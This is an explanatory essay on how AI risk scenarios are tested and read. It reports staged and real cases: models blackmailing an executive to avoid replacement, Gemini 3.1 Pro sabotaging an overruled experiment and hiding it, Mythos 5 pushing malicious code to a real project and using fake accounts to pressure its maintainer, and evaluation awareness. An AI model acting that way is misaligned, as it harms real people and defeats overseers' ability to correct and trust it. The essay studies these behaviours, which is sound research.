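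California's law SB 53 describes scenarios in less detail but defines harm more precisely. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, and the invented company's problems begin with such use. The law's definition sets a threshold only for severity, while American aviation rules also limit probability, requiring that a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

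*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways in only two, those of Meta and xAI. The most detailed was xAI's five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. None of the twelve companies published probabilities or severity scores for its risk models. The review covered only these documents, so the companies may do more in private. None of the policies gave the highest probability of severe harm the company would accept, so a board that received an estimate of 33 percent would have no stated limit to compare it with.

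## Staging a hypothetical situation for a real AI model

Anyone estimating the invented company's risk needs to know how likely its models are to resist correction. Researchers can get some evidence from a staged test, which puts a real AI model in a fictional situation.

### Turning a story into an experiment

The researchers have to give the model a role, a goal, some information and a set of choices. In the scenario where the model finds a memo about its own retraining, it is a research assistant whose goal is to improve the next model. The assistant can carry on working, write to the staff to object, or change the training script.

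A single run shows little about how the model tends to behave, because its output varies even when the input is identical. The researchers therefore run the test many times, then change one feature and repeat the runs. Suppose the model changes the script in 30 of 200 runs (the numbers are invented), which could be resistance to retraining. To check, the researchers replace the memo about retraining with one about parking. If the model still changes the script in 28 of 200 runs, the threat of retraining has almost no effect, and the model is probably just tidying code that it has permission to edit. If the figure drops to 2 of 200, the retraining memo does affect the model's behavior.

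### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

The best-known staged test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025). In the first demonstration, the company's own model Claude Sonnet 3.6 played "Alex", which monitored email at the fictional firm Summit Bridge and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the firm would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had a more global focus, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. The model listed several options, including accepting the shutdown, then sent Johnson a veiled threat.

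The researchers then turned the situation into plain text so they could run it many times, and gave it to 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. They varied two possible motives separately.

| | The firm will replace the model | The firm will keep the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm's direction conflicts with the model's goal** | The replacement has the opposite goal | Only the firm's strategy changes |
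| **No conflict** | The replacement is simply a better model | Control condition |

With both motives present, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson in 96 of 100 runs. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, but only 15 percent for GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did until a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 percent. Either motive alone produced harmful behaviour in some models, while the control condition produced none. No prompt told a model to blackmail anyone, and models often disobeyed direct orders not to.

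In a separate experiment, the researchers told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real.

### What a rate of 96 percent measures

One run is enough to show that a model can blackmail somebody, but showing how often it would do so in ordinary use is much harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute draws a similar distinction between testing what models can do and testing whether they will misbehave given the chance.

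The rate of blackmail in ordinary use also depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose people use a model for 100 million work sessions a year, and it resorts to blackmail in 80 percent of situations like the one at Summit Bridge. If one session in ten million is like that, there will be about 8 cases of blackmail a year. If one in a hundred thousand is, there will be about 800. The test provides the 80 percent but not the frequency of such sessions, which affects the total just as much. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way at work as in the test.

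Anthropic did not present its rates as estimates for ordinary use. In 2025 it knew of no such case in real deployments, and it thought its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur. The researchers had also removed the easy alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. Models generally preferred an ethical option when they had one, so the 96 percent rate describes how a model behaves when it has no good option.

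Researchers who search for failures tend to publish the scenarios that produced them, as *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) openly acknowledges. In one of its scenarios, a coding agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and the project lead has overruled the agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most of the other eleven models sometimes interfered openly, but only one hid any interference, in a single run.

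This doesn't establish that Gemini is the worst of the twelve. Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario by testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that another model's low rate may only mean they didn't find the version that would elicit the behavior. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A result of 11 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 34 to 74 percent, and a model that hides its interference one time in twenty would have about a 36 percent chance of never doing so in 20 runs.

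### The objection that the tests are contrived

The Summit Bridge inbox contains a threat, a deadline and a guilty secret, as a thriller would. AI models learn from text that includes a lot of fiction, so a model might send the threatening email because that is what a character in a thriller would do. The email would then be weak evidence of the model's own aims.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare the wider field of research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape research attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. In the best-known case, the psychologist Herbert Terrace changed his mind after reviewing videotapes of his chimpanzee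 Nim, concluding that much of Nim's signing copied his teachers.

The paper comes from UK AISI, which runs staged tests itself, and recommends continuing this research more rigorously. The complaint about anecdotes applies better to a widely shared screenshot of one blackmail email than to a study with 100 runs per model and a control condition. The complaint about theory is harder to answer, because counting blackmail emails doesn't explain why a model sends them.

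Anthropic defends the tests by saying it closed off the alternatives on purpose, so that any misbehaviour would take one form that researchers could compare across models. This is the same kind of simplification that makes a thought experiment useful. Anthropic's argument is a good reason to compare models under identical conditions, but not to treat the rates of misbehaviour as forecasts.

The control condition doesn't rule out the possibility that the model was treating the scenario as fiction. The blackmail disappeared when the model had no motive for it, but a model playing out a story would also have no reason to include blackmail if nobody threatened its character.

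The experiment in which Claude first judged whether the situation was real is stronger evidence. If the model were only playing a part, we would expect it to blackmail more often when it said it was in a test, but it did so less often. However, the researchers grouped the runs by Claude's own statements rather than at random, so whatever pushed a run toward blackmail might also have pushed it toward calling the situation real. In a better experiment, the researchers would control the information the model gets about whether its victim exists.

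Lynch and colleagues also cite an incident that nobody staged. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that this kind of coercion doesn't require a contrived inbox.

### A real incident, replayed

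In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that such tests deliberately gave models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

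The model's reasoning referred to the maintainer as a "persona", which suggests a fairly innocent explanation. The model, knowing it was in an exercise, may have mistaken a real person for part of it. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the institute's researchers as saying they did not yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

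Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for the institute. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there, and the researchers could edit that summary. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code.
2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
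3. They added clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet was real. There were nine versions, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications.
4. They let the model continue 25 times from each version. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses to its actions, so it could not harm anyone.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

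With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared a further one in every run. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it was mistaken about the maintainer, correcting the mistake should have stopped at least some of the attacks.

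An explicit prohibition worked much better. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications reduced attacks to 3 of 25 runs, though 12 percent is still a worrying rate of disobedience to an order not to attack someone.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

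Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5, which was deployed in June 2026, sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation. The researchers found no comparably bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was real, and they call the pattern "motivated reasoning". Summerfield and colleagues' warning about human traits applies to that phrase. The evidence shows that the model's errors consistently favoured carrying on with the task, but the researchers concede that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

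Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of its runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). These rates are for a model already close to attacking, so they don't show how often it would get that far. In the original test, only about one run in five included any unsanctioned action.

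### When the model suspects a test

A replay is fictional, and a model may recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This can make the test exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. It can also make the test understate the danger, since the model may behave better than usual if it thinks somebody is checking its behaviour.

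To find out whether the July incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
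| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is hard to interpret because the model usually said, correctly, that its surroundings were fake. The researchers therefore left the model out of their main analysis of the replays.

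The low figures for the newest Anthropic models are also ambiguous. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2 percent of runs, but the models released after it mentioned this much more often. These later models may be better behaved or only better at recognising a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

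A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In 12 of 20 runs of an experiment that Lynch and colleagues staged at an AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that it might be in an evaluation. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean anything.

These problems also limit what good behaviour in a test can show. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) staged a scenario in which four models worked as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, to test whether they would sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help. Writing about later models, UK AISI cautions that good behaviour in such tests does not prove that a model will never undermine safety work, because the model may have recognised the test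 and the institute tried only a limited number of scenarios.

Models sometimes say they are in a simulation when the situation is real, so researchers can't safely discard every run in which a model says this. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of such statements in 0.76 percent of its real internal traffic. In another group of incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model calls the situation simulated. This is sensible advice for deciding whether a model has a problem, but it doesn't make the rate of bad behaviour in a simulation a good estimate of the rate outside it.

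Researchers therefore need to measure how realistic a test seems to the model. They can count how often it voices suspicion in its written reasoning, or ask it afterwards what the test was for. The two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, but when researchers asked an open question about the purpose, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted a thought the model didn't have while working, or the written reasoning may omit some of what the model was thinking.

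A third method is to mix staged transcripts with real ones and ask a model to sort them. If a designer mixes 100 of each, a model that sorts 104 of the 200 correctly is doing no better than chance. If it sorts 180 correctly, it can distinguish them, and the designer can ask which details identified the staged ones. The result applies only to the model tested, because a more capable one may detect differences that it missed.

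### Designing a test for the invented company

To test whether its research model would alter the training script to protect its own aims, the company needs at least three versions of the memo. One announces retraining that will change the model's aims, another announces retraining that will only make it faster, and a control version mentions no retraining. If the model alters the script about equally often in the first two, it may resist any retraining, or it may be more likely to edit a script that someone has pointed out to it. If it alters the script only in the first, the threat to its aims is a better explanation.

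The company should test each version with several wordings, since a small addition raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from zero to 12 percent. If the model alters the script in 40 percent of runs with one wording and almost never with four others, the company has learned about the effect of that wording. It should publish all five rates, not only the highest.

Before the first run, the researchers should write down the most innocent explanation for the behaviour they are looking for and build a version of the scenario that tests it. For example, the model might alter the script because it has found a bug, so one version should contain a script with no bugs. The institute's replay was informative because it tested an innocent explanation by changing what the model knew about its target.

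A reassuring result needs the same scrutiny. In the 100-challenge test, Claude Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8 percent might have been higher in a longer test. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Both would look like restraint in a table of attack rates, but only Opus 5's reasoning gives the company any reason to expect the model to hold back when no practical obstacle prevents the attack.

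The company should also keep every transcript, including the dull ones. In all these studies an AI model did much of the classifying, and readers can check its decisions only if they can see what it read. Lynch and colleagues published all 240 transcripts from the experiment at the AI company. When transcripts contain private details or usable attack methods, the company can publish the design and the rates and let an independent body read the transcripts. UK AISI similarly gave METR, an outside evaluation group, access to its transcripts.

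Finally, the test servers should not be connected to the company's real training system. If they are connected, a model that alters the script will have actually interfered with its own retraining.

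## Labelling a scenario as hypothetical, and how readers take it

People who read a published scenario usually know it is fictional because the author has told them, whereas a model in a staged test may not detect that its situation is fictional. Even so, readers may find the events more likely after reading about them, and a one-line disclaimer probably does little to prevent that.

### The Citrini memo

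On February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a memo dated June 30, 2028 and written with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. In its scenario, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its peak. Companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies that lose sales cut costs by buying more AI. Software firms default on their loans, and even borrowers with excellent credit begin to miss mortgage payments.

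The memo's preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to prepare readers for "left tail risks", investors' jargon for bad outcomes with a low probability. The last paragraphs remind readers that it is still February 2026 and that some of the events won't happen. The thousands of words in between are written in the past tense, with invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times. They also include real facts, which the layout doesn't distinguish from the invented ones. For example, investors did buy the software company Zendesk for $10.2 billion in 2022, but its default in September 2027 is made up. The memo never gives a probability for the crisis.

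On Monday the Dow Jones index fell about 800 points, or 1.7 percent. McLean (2026) writes in *Will AI Doom Us All?* that the memo made the market plummet and that shares lost some $700 billion, nearly all of it in the first hour. Mastercard, DoorDash and Blackstone fell much further than the index and seemed to have nothing in common except that the memo mentioned them.

The economist Paul Krugman is more careful about the cause, writing in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* only that the memo may have played a role, since it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. Investors had other reasons to sell. The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had imposed new ones, and many people feared an American attack on Iran. The falls in particular companies' share prices are better evidence than the fall in the index, because tariffs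 don't obviously hurt a food delivery app. Still, the memo names dozens of companies, including some that prosper in the story, such as Nvidia. A proper test would compare all of them with similar companies that the memo left out.

Even if the memo did cause the fall, investors need not have mistaken it for a prediction. Suppose a crisis like the one in the memo would cut share prices by a third. An investor who had never thought of such a crisis, and now considers it five percentage points more likely, should value shares about 1.7 percent lower (0.05 × 33). That investor could have understood the disclaimer and still had a reason to sell. Others may have sold only because they expected everybody else to.

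The evidence of misreading is clearer in the press. In the Fortune article *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that Citrini "predicts" a bloodbath in private lending and insists that software and consulting jobs are currently collapsing. The memo dates the collapse in job advertisements to the end of 2026, ten months after the article appeared.

### What the label excuses

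Lichtenberg was reporting on a rebuttal by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities, who mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of employment "with significant certainty from a hypothetical scenario posted on Substack". The authors had claimed no such certainty, so the disclaimer is a fair answer to this. It is also a fair answer to Flight's point that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year, since that rise is weak evidence against a slump set months later in the story.

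Flight's other objections are about causes, and the disclaimer doesn't answer them. The memo describes its cycle of layoffs as having "no natural brake". Flight replies that automation increases demand for computing power and so raises its price, and that companies will stop replacing workers on any task where computing costs more than a worker. He and Krugman also argue that higher productivity lowers prices and raises incomes elsewhere, so total spending needn't fall. Krugman allows an exception if the people and firms that lose out are deep in debt, but he saw no evidence of that. The memo's long passages on mortgages and software loans are meant to provide that evidence. Lichtenberg reports a partial defence by the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who pointed to the early Industrial Revolution in Britain, when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

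An author who calls a story a scenario is not claiming that it will happen, but is still claiming that each event would lead to the next. The memo is therefore a poor scenario, as well as a poor prediction, if something would naturally slow or stop that chain of events.

The disclaimer also makes the authors' record hard to judge. In the memo, job openings in America fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, which anyone can check. The authors can say they weren't predicting if the figure turns out wrong, but their admirers will probably remember it as a prediction if it turns out right.

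Krugman compares the episode to October 30, 1938, when Orson Welles broadcast *The War of the Worlds* as if CBS were reporting a Martian invasion. The programme occasionally told listeners that it was a drama, but by Krugman's account thousands of Americans panicked. He thinks they were already on edge because of the Depression and the approach of war, as investors were in 2026. Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. Listeners who tuned in late could miss the announcement, just as people who see a screenshot of an invented Bloomberg headline on social media can miss the label saying it is hypothetical.

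### The date in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was meant as a prediction, although its introduction calls the story one of many possible futures. Many readers took the title to mean that the team behind it expected AGI in 2027. On November 22, 2025, the team added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they didn't know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

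A median is the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent. It can be years later than the most likely year, as in these invented figures:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 14% | 22% |
| 2028 | 12% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48% | |

If no later year has more than a 14 percent chance, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, although AGI probably won't have arrived by the end of 2027. The median is in 2030. A story based on the most likely year will therefore often use a date earlier than the author's median. The note would have been more useful in April, when most people first read the story.

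Other readers overestimated the team's confidence about the ending. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated eight days after the note, El Louadi (2025) writes that *AI 2027* asserts that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Humanity survives in one of the scenario's two endings. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the most common misunderstanding was to think the team was more confident than it was, though he thought most readers avoided it. El Louadi misstates the scenario's claims, but a title containing a year, followed by a month-by-month account, encourages that reading.

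### Experiments on detail and imagination

Psychologists were studying how detail makes a story more convincing decades before *AI 2027*. In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it requires the first to happen too. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times the 0.14 percent for the suspension alone.

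Adding detail also raised the estimates for other events. The forecasters put the chance of a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, or 0.36 percent when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a separate test with 245 students, the estimate was 2.2 percent for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1 percent for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

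Each forecaster saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. Perhaps the first group hadn't thought of Poland, and the second was right to give a higher estimate after reading a believable cause. In that case the first group's mistake was a failure of imagination, which scenario writers hope to correct. However, we cannot tell from the experiment whether 0.47 percent was an improvement on 0.14 percent or an overreaction. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that something could happen, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities.

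Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even when people don't explain what would cause it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory, and also having to explain the result made no difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win–loss record didn't differ.

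All of these students knew they were imagining. If being told to imagine an event can make it seem more likely, a line telling readers that a story is imaginary seems unlikely to do much to prevent that effect. None of these experiments tested such a line directly. Researchers could give the Citrini memo to one group with its disclaimers and to another without them, then ask both groups, and a third that read nothing, to estimate the chance of 10 percent unemployment by mid-2028. If the first two groups gave the same answer and the third gave a lower one, the disclaimers would have had no effect.

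### When experts consider many scenarios

Working through scenarios can make outcomes seem more likely even to experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, as scenario consultants do with their clients. According to a summary of his book by Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

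The experts had also raised their estimates for things that then didn't happen. This error was worst among specialists in the country concerned who were "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, dismissed the strange possibilities and avoided this error. Since foxes are usually the better forecasters, a vivid set of scenarios may do the most to mislead the people most worth asking.

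Canada's survival is only one outcome, and the foxes would have looked wise if Quebec had left. But probabilities that add up to 158 percent are wrong whatever happens. They are also easy to correct roughly by dividing each one by 1.58, so an outcome that an expert put at 60 percent becomes 38 percent.

Training can help people use scenarios better. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training, or no training. Each training module took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught forecasters to imagine more futures, draw decision trees, and avoid probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and beware of overconfidence.

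The forecasters then spent months answering questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The table gives their Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

| First year | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
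| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Overall, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training. The differences are small. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the actual outcome a 53 percent chance scores 0.44, and one who gives it 55 percent scores about 0.41. Scenario training seems to have helped most in the first week, when forecasters have the least news to go on and may gain most from thinking of new possibilities. By the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams with no training. Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training in the second year, when they kept only the most effective methods.

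The result fits Tetlock's earlier one better than it first appears, because this training included a warning against the mistake his experts made. The participants also wrote their own scenarios before giving probabilities, whereas a board that reads someone else's story gets neither that practice nor the warning.

### What headlines about AI catastrophe do

Critics often worry that stories about AI catastrophe distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five short news items about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

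The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 points could have been due to chance. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests and didn't reappear in the third experiment. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

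A few alarming headlines make people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and apparently no less worried about other things. A two-hour story with characters and dates might have a larger effect, or it might bore people. The experiments also don't show whether such stories distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention as things they could still divert.

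Some readers may disengage. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication about extinction hasn't produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. They report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health instead. If they are right, an author who wants to persuade may lose more readers to indifference than to panic.

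### Good stories and likely futures

Bostrom described a related problem he called good-story bias. People get much of their sense of what is realistic from films and novels, so they overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. Few films end with humanity dying out without warning and with nothing to replace it. A film in which heroes fight off an army of robots is much more fun to watch, although the future it describes may be less likely. Bostrom suggests correcting for this bias by giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. Some of the boring possibilities are also fatal, so this correction could raise the total estimate of existential risk.

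An arts and humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point about the books of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. The scholar said that their wonderful stories make the danger of AGI easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk comes from AGI.

The invented case has this bias too. An engineer makes a discovery in October, which gives the story a climax. In a duller version, the staff approve a few changes each week that they only half understand. Nobody discovers anything, and the company loses control gradually. Few writers would write this version, though it may be more likely because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing.

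Governments have also acted on fictional scenarios. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) recounts that President Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. President Reagan asked about the security of America's nuclear command system after watching *WarGames*, in which a computer nearly starts a nuclear war. Both responses may have been sensible, but neither was based on evidence about how likely the plot was.

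### Stories that change what happens

A published scenario can also affect the events it describes. Montgomery and Nelson cite research by Nancy Kanwisher reporting that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, an unlikely event. Planning for such an attack led to keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, which raised the chance of an accidental war. Planners' repeated rehearsal of the attack was enough to have this effect, even if nobody believed the attack was probable.

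jasmi.news put this worry to Kokotajlo in two parts. The first is that AI models learn from text on the internet, so a model trained on many stories of AI takeover might come to behave like the AI in them. Kokotajlo thinks a company is already in deep trouble if its system is safe only because it wasn't trained on such stories. He compares this to finding raccoons living in the machinery of a moon rocket. You should take them out, but you still shouldn't board the rocket. Similarly, he thinks companies should remove *AI 2027* from the training data if it matters, but still distrust the system.

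This is a good argument against relying on censorship for safety, but a weaker reason for authors not to care. Companies may build fragile systems, and then even a small push in the wrong direction matters. Learning how large that push is requires experiments with real models rather than the rocket analogy.

Kokotajlo takes the second part, which concerns people, more seriously. He fears that AI companies will show *AI 2027* to investors to raise money and go faster, or cite its race with China as a reason to cut corners on safety. He told the interviewer that this keeps him up at night a bit. In his defence, he says that the companies would have found some other justification for what they already wanted to do, and that the benefit of a better-informed public easily outweighs the harm. If a bus is heading for a cliff, he says, the passengers shouldn't keep quiet for fear that the driver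 will accelerate.

The two points are in tension because one depends on stories having little influence and the other on their having a lot. Both can be true if the companies have already decided and the public hasn't. But some officials are also undecided, and the story could push them toward slowing down or racing.

### Writing a better label

A useful label gives the author's estimate of how likely the scenario is. The word "plausible" is too vague, because readers can take it to mean anything from 1 to 60 percent.

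Counts seem to work better than percentages. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65 percent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 percent gave the narrower group the higher number. That share fell to 11 percent when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. The invented case could include the estimate that, of 100 companies in the same position, about 33 would lose control of their models by this route. This figure comes from five steps with a probability of 0.8 each, and giving it as a count lets readers picture the other 67 companies.

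The author should also separate details that the conclusion depends on from those that only make the scenario more vivid. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* advises readers to challenge every specific in a prediction. For example, if a futurist says that China will start an arms race, readers should ask how he knows it will be China. An author can address such challenges in advance with a short table that sorts the details into these two groups.

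| Detail | If the author removed it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The models write the tests for their successors | Staff could still catch the biased selection | Load-bearing, 80% |
| Retraining and going back to an older model both fail | The company would recover | Load-bearing, 80% |
| Seven months pass between the handover and the discovery | With three years, somebody would probably react | Load-bearing, a guess |
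| The discovery comes in October | Nothing would change | Colour |
| An engineer makes the discovery | Somebody else would make it | Colour |

(The percentages assume that the earlier steps have already happened.)

A scenario should be labelled as hypothetical beside its claims as well as at the front. Citrini Research could have printed "invented" on each of its headlines. That would have made the piece less fun to read, but the label would have stayed visible in a screenshot. *AI 2027* could have given its median dates under the title.

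Publishing several branches helps readers see that the future is open. Kokotajlo hopes that a tree of scenarios will remove the illusion of certainty. However, *AI 2027* already had two endings when El Louadi read it as near-certain doom. Montgomery and Nelson warn that decision-makers who receive several scenarios often fix on one anyway. Tetlock's experts instead believed a little too much in all of them.

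Both problems are smaller if the author gives each branch a probability, includes one for everything not described, and makes the total 100 percent. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, propose combining scenario planning with probability forecasting as a general method. For the invented company, the author might give 33 percent to the loss of control, 45 percent to the version in which the staff catch the biased tests in July, and 22 percent to everything else. A board member who thinks 45 percent is too high can then say so, and has to decide which of the other two figures should go up.

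## Judging a finished scenario

A good label tells readers how likely the author thinks a scenario is, but someone other than the author should check whether that estimate is justified. At first, a reviewer can examine only the story. Once some of its dates have passed, the reviewer can also compare the story with what happened.

### Five tests

Scenario planners commonly want a scenario to be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to a decision and different from the others in its set, with assumptions that readers can trace. Two careful reviewers could accept all five criteria and still disagree about which scenarios meet them, so each criterion needs a test with a yes-or-no answer.

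| Criterion | The scenario fails if a reviewer can... |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | name a known fact or an affordable response that would stop a step, when the story gives no reason why it doesn't |
| Internal consistency | find two dates, quantities or events in the story that cannot both be true |
| Relevance | show that the reader would make the same decision without the story |
| Difference | show that another scenario in the set favours the same decision for the same reasons |
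| Traceable assumptions | find a load-bearing detail with no source, no calculation and no label saying it is a guess |

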